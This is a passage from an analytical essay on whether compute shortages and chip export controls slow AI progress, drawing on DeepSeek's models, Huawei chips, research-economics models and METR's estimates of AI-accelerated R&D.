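Several of the ideas were also already available. Researchers had used mixtures of experts in language models since 2017, and Nvidia's chips had supported 8-bit training for some time, although no large open model had used it. Nvidia had announced that its next generation of chips, Blackwell, would scale small blocks of numbers in hardware, much as DeepSeek did in software. DeepSeek deserves credit for making these methods work together at a size nobody had published before. But much of its work was adopting techniques that others had set aside, and the industry was heading towards some of them anyway.

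### What the training cost leaves out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to its technical report, that figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the billions that American companies spend, though newspapers often compare the two.

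DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, though nobody outside the company has confirmed the chip count. If it is right, and ignoring differences between chip models, DeepSeek could have repeated the V3 training run more than 150 times in a year. Whatever the true count, a developer with a small final training run can have a large research budget, as the example of Anthropic showed earlier.

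### Did scarcity cause the savings?

The best evidence that the shortage made DeepSeek more inventive comes from its own engineers. Zhao and colleagues write that they designed V3 around the hardware's limits. During training they avoided the common method of splitting single calculations across several chips, because the H800's links were too slow for it. They built a network that could connect 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", which gave them a reason to get more out of each chip.

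Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, made the opposing case in early 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". Amodei judged V3 to be weaker than the American models, by about as much as if its training budget had been halved. Treating those models as about a year old, he concluded that a model of V3's quality should cost about 4 × 2 = 8 times less to train, without any special ingenuity, and that V3 was at best on this trend and probably behind it.

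The conclusion depends on how fast costs are assumed to have been falling. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 was about 5.4 times cheaper. If costs were falling twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, the trend would predict a model only 4 times cheaper, and DeepSeek would have beaten it. If they were falling tenfold a year, Epoch's best guess, the trend would predict one 20 times cheaper, and DeepSeek would be far behind. Amodei also wants stricter export controls, and his case would be weaker if they had made Chinese companies more inventive.

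Even so, Amodei is probably closer to the truth about the size of the gains. Companies with plenty of chips were cutting costs at a similar pace, which suggests background progress. If V3 was on trend, the formula implies that invention recovered none of the loss. The controls did change what DeepSeek worked on, though, since an American developer with H100s had much less reason to write special code for slow links between chips.

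Through that work, a restriction on bandwidth led to methods that make bandwidth less valuable. DeepSeek's technical report on its next major model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a finer way of overlapping communication and computation that runs models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as ordinary methods, on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. DeepSeek calculates that with this method, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6 trillion operations per second, and that chip makers gain little by providing faster links than that.

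### Has the gap with American models closed?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its pretraining took about 1e25 FLOP, roughly three times as much as V3's. The two releases were 16 months apart, so DeepSeek's pretraining compute grew about 2.3-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs worldwide.

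DeepSeek said publicly that "the throughput of V4-Pro is currently very limited" because it lacked high-end computing power, according to a translation in China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*. It expected to cut the model's price once Huawei's Ascend 950 chips shipped in large numbers in the second half of 2026. In October, SemiAnalysis analysts Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

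Several people and organizations have estimated how far Chinese models lag. Amodei put V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be 3 to 6 months behind the best models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the same model and put the lag at about 8 months. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity skills and led all other models that anyone can download. Apart from DeepSeek's own estimate, these suggest that the gap has stayed above half a year and has not grown much.

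One could take a steady gap between DeepSeek's models and the leaders' as support for the strong claim that a chip shortage barely delays progress. If DeepSeek's compute grew less than half as fast as the leaders' while its models improved just as quickly, better algorithms would seem to have made up the whole difference.

One problem with this argument is that companies that are behind can copy the leaders. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed with o1 that reinforcement learning worked for reasoning, and Amodei thinks R1 essentially replicated it. DeepSeek's progress therefore includes inventions that other companies made with far more chips. If a shortage hit everyone, there would be no better-supplied company to copy. Another problem is that the gap between DeepSeek and the leaders is measured in months. If the leading models improve faster each year, a constant lag means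 a growing difference in ability.

The third problem is that Chinese developers have not lost access to American chips. Many rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In November 2025, CAISI judged a model from Moonshot, a Beijing company, to be the most capable Chinese model. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to American chips entirely.

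The forecast is second-hand, and a company has reason to exaggerate how much a rule harms it. But if the forecast is accurate, Moonshot, one of China's best developers, which has worked under export controls since it was founded, does not expect invention to make up for the missing chips. The forecast is easy to check against Moonshot's public release dates.

### Chinese chips and foreign equipment

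China has put much of its effort into making its own chips, a response to scarcity that resembles what suppliers did after the 2007 export rule. Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important. The newest, the Ascend 950PR, is faster than the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the controls, but slower than Nvidia's H200, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race*.

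The main constraint is manufacturing. Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 of its 950-series chips in 2026, but SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, has little capacity to make advanced chips. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Scarcity has led Huawei to waste less. Shan and Patel describe how only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet the full specification, so it sells many versions of each chip and pairs the weaker memory with the weaker processors. Nvidia sorts its processors by quality but not its memory.

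Chinese chips are much better established for running models than for training them. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that in June 2026 a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 older Ascend chips for the post-training of V4-Pro, the stages that follow pretraining. That was progress, but post-training used only 0.2 percent of the chip hours in V3's final run. Its share has probably grown since then with reinforcement learning. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training. Reports conflict about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that it used Ascend chips, while the South China Morning Post wrote that the best Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

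Software has been another obstacle, because most code for running AI models is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting it to Huawei's Ascend chips took a long time. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run one of its models on Ascend chips, which should save other companies much of that work, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

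DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Li (2026) describes this as a possible extension of its partnership with Huawei from running models to training them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a Chinese newspaper that relied on industry sources. If it happens, it will be about five years after the first export controls, whereas the supply of chips fell within months of them.

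Buying substitutes was faster than inventing them. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) examined monthly exports to China from 2017 to 2024 in 32 categories of chips, chipmaking machines and related goods. They compared products restricted by new American rules with unrestricted ones.

American exports of the restricted chips fell 21 percent. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose 66.2 percent, about $11.5 billion above the yearly average before the controls. Exports rose 139 percent from the European Union and 65 percent from Japan, but fell from Taiwan. The overall increase became clear after about eight months.

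This is substitution rather than invention, because Chinese companies bought foreign machines to make more chips at home. Some may have stocked up because they expected tighter rules. The two percentages concern different products, so they don't cancel out, and extra machines for making older kinds of chip do little for AI developers. Customs categories are also too broad to separate AI chips from others, so the fall in AI chips may be much larger than 21 percent.

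### Has the memory shortage produced memory-saving methods?

Developers have found many ways to use less memory, but most came before the shortage of 2026. Multi-query attention dates from 2019 and DeepSeek's compressed attention from 2024. DeepSeek's V4 model goes further. In some layers it merges the cached records of neighbouring tokens and then reads only the most relevant ones. In others it merges far more tokens into each record but reads every record. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of what its predecessor, V3.2, would need. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so its engineers must have done most of the design work before memory prices rose.

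The pressure to save memory predates the prices of 2026. Zhao and colleagues write that language models' memory needs were growing more than 1,000 percent a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grew less than 50 percent. Engineers see this directly, because a chip does no useful work while it waits for memory. Their efforts to save memory therefore look more like a response to one of Rosenberg's focusing devices than a response to price. The first methods that could reflect 2026 prices will probably appear in models released in 2027.

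Other responses replace fast memory with something cheaper. V4 can keep parts of its cache on disk and reuse them when several requests begin with the same text. Hardware has also improved. Epoch AI found that the total capacity of AI chips to run agents, systems that work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from newer chips. Faster memory probably accounts for some of it, but those chips were also designed before the shortage.

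DeepSeek used most of V4's savings to handle longer texts. A cache for a million tokens would take 7 gigabytes in V4-Pro and 70 in V3.2, if V3.2 stores about as much per token as V3. V3's cache for its longest conversation, 128,000 tokens, took 9 gigabytes. A full-length conversation therefore needs nearly as much memory as before, but it can be about eight times longer.

### Do more efficient models reduce the demand for chips?

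Greater efficiency can raise total use of the input it saves. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, a strong form of the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons made the argument in 1865 about coal and steam engines.

Whether a more efficient method reduces total compute use depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If a new method halves both the compute needed for each answer and the price of an answer, and the price elasticity of demand is *e*, customers buy 2^*e* times as many answers. Total compute use therefore changes by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1). It falls by 29 percent if *e* is 0.5 and rises by 41 percent if *e* is 1.5.

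Nvidia's shares dropped about 17 percent when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, as investors seemed to expect AI companies to spend less. Amodei argued that companies would spend more in total because each dollar now buys more, and better models are so valuable that they put every saving into training a stronger one.

Spending since then fits Amodei's prediction. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and buyers have made memory scarce. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while algorithms have been improving quickly. But this growth doesn't measure the rebound, because AI models also became able to do much more, which would have brought in customers even at the old prices. Measuring the rebound would require an efficiency gain that reached only some developers.

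A rebound also affects a single company differently from the market as a whole. DeepSeek could not get enough chips for V4-Pro at any reasonable price, so a method that halved the compute per answer would let it serve twice as many customers with the chips it had, however much demand grew. Across the market, efficiency doesn't end the shortage when demand is strong, because other buyers quickly take any chips it frees. Chips therefore stay expensive, and the reward for the next compute-saving method stays high.

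## Can algorithms keep improving while compute is short?

AI researchers rely far more on the input they are trying to save than cotton engineers did in 1862. An engineer could build and test a better cotton gin with iron, tools and a few sacks of Indian cotton, so the blockade made the gin more valuable but did little to stop the work. To learn whether a new method saves compute, AI researchers usually train one model with it and one without it, and both use chip time.

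Developers also need chips for the final training run and for the AI agents that now do part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI systems that help to improve AI, treats each of these uses as a possible bottleneck, alongside human researchers. A chip shortage would limit all these uses of chips at once.

### What earlier methods cost to develop

The most direct evidence on how much compute research needs is the catalogue of 36 pretraining methods from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned at the start. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Some methods need many chips but only for a short time, so Barnett also recorded how much arithmetic the hardware could do per second. The table gives four examples, with hardware expressed in H100 equivalents.

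| Method | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of nearly all current language models | 4e19 | 0.1 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range more cheaply | 1.4e20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reorders arithmetic so that the chip reads its memory less often | 6.2e20 | 2.5 |

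The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 90,000 times as much compute as all their published experiments combined.

Methods like ZeRO give the same mathematical result as the software they replace, so a few training steps are enough to check them. Nine of the 36 methods took negligible compute for this reason.

Barnett then worked out that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have prevented researchers from developing about half of the methods, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

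The compute requirements are rising, though. Among methods that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent range of 1.86 to 3.38, and the amount of hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Chips' performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If FLOP use keeps growing at this rate, a fixed cap on compute will become ten times tighter in two and a half years. By 2028 the median method would take 1e24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

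Chip sales have also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If experiments need 2.5 times more compute each year, that growth has been just enough to run the same number of them, and any further slowdown would mean fewer experiments. But the trend in experiment compute may overstate the need. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware ran bigger experiments. Some of those researchers might have managed with less.

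The main gap in the data is failed experiments. Papers report the idea that worked, and if a team tried nine others using similar amounts of compute, the true figure is about ten times the published one. Barnett therefore calls the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The totals also leave out later tests at larger scale, the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. But they may overstate the compute needed in a shortage, because these researchers had plenty of chips. With fewer chips, they would probably run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

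Barnett's result also counts methods, not gains. Half the methods could have brought most of the improvement, or very little of it.

### Do better algorithms need bigger models?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that, over roughly a decade, better algorithms had improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. They warned that the estimate was an extrapolation and that some of the gains might depend on scale.

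Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out what produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, they saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the benefits overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76, still some 290 times short of the 22,000.

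Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, and about 77 times as much at the scale typical of 2017. By extending the curves to the typical scale of 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, they estimate 352 times as much.

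They also estimate a 3.7-fold gain from the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which replaced an earlier rule that gave large models too little text. Everything else adds a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

If this is right, a compute shortage would deprive developers of the extra benefit that existing methods bring as models grow. It would also make it harder to spot the next advance like the transformer, because a design that performs better only at large scale looks ordinary in a small test.

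The transformer is a partial counterexample to the second point. Its inventors recognised it with about 4e19 FLOP of experiments, long before anyone trained a model large enough to get the full benefit. So Barnett's finding and this one are compatible, since a method can take little compute to discover and still be much more useful to a company with a lot of compute.

The estimate for 2023 also extrapolates to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments covered. The largest models in the study had 29 million parameters, which take about 1e17 FLOP to train under the 20-to-1 rule. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an online forum, criticizes the study for testing only six components and none of the newer methods behind DeepSeek-V3 or Moonshot's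 Kimi K2, such as compressed attention. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

Progress at a fixed scale has also been faster than their component tests suggest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets, and trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP. Better methods raised efficiency 3.7-fold, and better data raised it 12-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, with no growth in compute. The test questions were fairly easy and the results noisy, but this is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring what developers could expect if training runs stopped growing. The rate is much lower than Epoch AI's estimates of sixfold or tenfold a year,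 which also cover larger models and private methods.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Economists would describe AI research as production with two inputs, and ask how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The function *F* combines the two inputs:

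F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ has the same meaning as in Acemoglu's theory. The table shows what it implies if the two inputs have equal weight and λ is 1.

| σ | Speed of research after compute halves | Labour needed to restore the old speed | Top speed with unlimited labour and the old compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 1.6× | no limit |
| 1 | 71% | 2× | no limit |
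| 0.83 | 70% | 2.2× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 69% | 2.6× | 5.7× |
| 0 | 50% | impossible | 1× |

Halving compute initially slows research by roughly 30 percent for any σ not close to zero. The value of σ mainly affects how much extra labour would help afterwards. In Acemoglu's theory, scarcity steers invention toward saving compute only if σ is below one, but at those values extra labour does the least to make up for missing compute. This weakens the strong claim that a shortage barely delays progress.

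Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. σ is the percentage by which a company seeking the lowest-cost mix of inputs increases its compute per researcher when compute gets 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. As models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of labour can replace a missing experiment.

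The two versions give different results because they measure price differently. One uses the price of a single operation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose even as it got cheaper, which happens when buyers use something in place of other things. The other uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute as it got more expensive, which happens when buyers can't do without something.

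The data can't show which version is right. Companies had not published how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which probably explains much of its close fit. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

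Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, which may provide better data.

### The argument over workarounds

Researchers have argued about σ mostly because of the software-driven acceleration mentioned earlier, which would need no new chips. Epoch AI objected that a shortage of compute would stop it. Epoch wrote that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy. One estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch thought the same value in AI research would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

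In the 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson calculates that at a σ of about 0.7, an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold, the ceiling in the table above. Davidson finds that implausibly low and expects a ceiling of at least 30-fold, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

One reason is that the manufacturing figures come from small changes, in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. They also apply to having more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers imagined that every researcher at a company was as good as its best one, and their median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

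Davidson also lists ways to get more out of the same chips. Researchers could run smaller experiments, design them more carefully, stop bad ones early and speed up every part of the software. These all take labour, so they become more worthwhile when compute gets scarcer relative to researchers. Better algorithms also help, because doubling training efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

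A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the best models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments. Davidson replies that the number of full-size experiments the world could run has fallen sharply in ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

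This is Davidson's best argument, because it relies on history rather than a formula borrowed from manufacturing. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the growth in model size made algorithmic progress look faster than it was, which could have hidden a slowdown. Of the workarounds, their results also cast the most doubt on small experiments. Davidson accepted in November 2026 that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for a software-driven acceleration, though only slightly.

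Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite these limits, AI systems could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### Small training runs, large research budgets

Recent statements by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, give some support to each side. He credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in ability, but also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports an Anthropic employee's clarification that the limit of 1e26 FLOP Kaplan gave for most of the year's models includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter there pointed out that the strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan's limit applies only to "most" models.

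Some of the gain came from methods that neither Barnett nor Gundlach and colleagues studied. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result.

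Developers can therefore improve models a lot without larger pretraining runs, though they needed a great deal of compute to find out how.

### Can AI systems do the missing research?

AI systems have already found ways to save compute. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program and uses automatic tests to pick the best ones. It found changes that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1 percent, a result that Whitfill and Wu cite. It also found a scheduling rule that, according to Google, recovered about 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in the company's data centres.

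These savings are valuable for a company of Google's size, but with training compute growing fivefold a year, a 1 percent saving equals about two days of growth. In 2026, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. The proof has probably saved no compute, because it concerns extremely large tables and AI chips are built for the ordinary method.

AI systems do far better on small, well-defined problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the test code must have had a lot of waste, and the code behind Google's or Anthropic's largest models has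 much less.

In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

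Estimates of the overall effect on AI progress have risen quickly. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated that progress was running at 1.15 to 1.2 times its normal speed, even though engineers were working 1.6 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and experiments still had to wait for compute.

In November the evaluation group METR published a much higher figure in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.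 METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Later that month another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing and electricity among the things that could stall progress, but considers a stall unlikely.

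Anthropic was also not short of compute while this happened. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute, and that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be an effective way to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such limits, with companies moving chips from research to serving customers. Their plan would work poorly if AI labour could easily replace experiments.

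Tadepalli's calculations use the formula given earlier from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers guessed that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thinks the true figure was lower. Under the formula, four times the labour would make research roughly 2.1 times faster with the same compute, and 1.6 times faster with half the compute. AI assistance could therefore more than offset a fairly severe shortage. But most of that assistance would have arrived without the shortage, so it counts as background progress and recovers none of the loss. If σ is close to zero, as in the second version by Whitfill and Wu, the extra labour would not help at all.

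AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving a company's compute slows research by only 27 percent when people do the work, because the number of staff stays the same. If AI agents did all the research, halving the compute would halve both the agents and the experiments, and research would run at half speed. More efficient models would offset some of this by letting the same chips run more agents, but a company that had automated its research would still lose more from a chip shortage, relative to its normal pace, than one that relied on people.

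## How many years would a bottleneck cost?

To estimate the delay in years, a forecaster needs to know how much a bottleneck slows the growth of compute, how much AI progress slows as a result, and how far away the goal is. Knowing that a company does research more slowly when it loses half its compute isn't enough. If progress drops to a third of its old pace, a goal that was one year away when the slowdown began arrives two years late, and a goal that was three years away arrives six years late.

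### A model in which ability follows compute

The time-horizon forecast by Whitfill and colleagues is the most explicit attempt to link compute to ability. It starts from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. *A* × *C* is effective compute, so the equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute and nothing else. The second describes how algorithms improve:

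dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is the research equation of Whitfill and Wu with experimental compute, *E*, as the only input. The exponent λ means the same as before, and a higher β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, θ × E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it because the easy ideas have already been found. If *E* grows at a constant percentage rate, the two effects eventually balance, and algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.

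If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate *g*, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1 percent. All these growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year.

In the Llama and Qwen model families, γ was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. A separate estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. With these values, each 1 percent of growth in compute brings about 0.89 percent of growth in the time horizon. About half comes directly from larger training runs and the rest from better algorithms.

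From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Whitfill and colleagues infer that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 37, which implies that compute grew about 3.9-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 2-fold a year, algorithms would improve only about 1.9-fold a year, and the time horizon would double every 14 months.

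This proportional relationship holds only if γ stays constant. In the model, steady growth of both compute and time horizon over six years implies a constant γ. Tests on Llama and Qwen mostly support this. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within model families, and 95 percent after correcting for how much text each model was trained on. But the largest models did slightly worse than the fitted line predicted, and allowing γ to fall with scale made the forecast delays longer.

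Nothing in the model responds to prices. When compute becomes scarce, θ, λ and β stay fixed, so researchers never switch to methods that save compute. The formula for the share of a loss that invention recovers gives about −95 percent. The model therefore assumes that both the strong claim, that a shortage barely delays progress, and the weak claim, that redirected effort recovers part of the loss, are false. It can show how long a delay would be under that assumption, but it can't test the assumption.

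It also leaves out the automation of research, because labour isn't an input. An appendix adds human researchers, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight and assuming that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff keeps growing at its usual pace. If AI systems did the research, labour could grow much faster, and the same formula implies that labour growing roughly sixfold a year would cancel the effect of the slowdown.

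### The delays it forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–30 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past pace until roughly 2028 and then slows.

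AI systems would then reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years late. They would reach 50 percent reliability on week-long tasks two years late, or seven years late if γ falls with scale.

The delay is longer under the stricter standard because the 80 percent horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent one. It has further to go when compute growth slows, so it covers more of the distance at the slower pace. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much progress developers make before 2028.

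AI agents have progressed faster than the old trend implied. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent using GPT-5, measured in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With a doubling every seven months, a 40-hour horizon would have arrived around January 2028. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, which includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

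At that pace, models would reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. The forecast slowdown doesn't begin until 2028, so it would not delay this milestone, though it could delay longer horizons.

The recent acceleration also counts against the model's central relationship. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. If γ and λ/β are unchanged, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that, far faster than any measured trend. Lorica reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration they found at Anthropic.

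The model may still hold despite the recent acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that put the recent growth at about tenfold a year, expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of compute spending. Developers had spent almost nothing on it at first, so they could increase that spending very quickly without buying many more chips. If this explains the acceleration, it was a one-time gain from moving compute to reinforcement learning, and the old relationship may return. The November figure shows no sign of that yet.

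### How far to trust the time horizon

The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by about four months.

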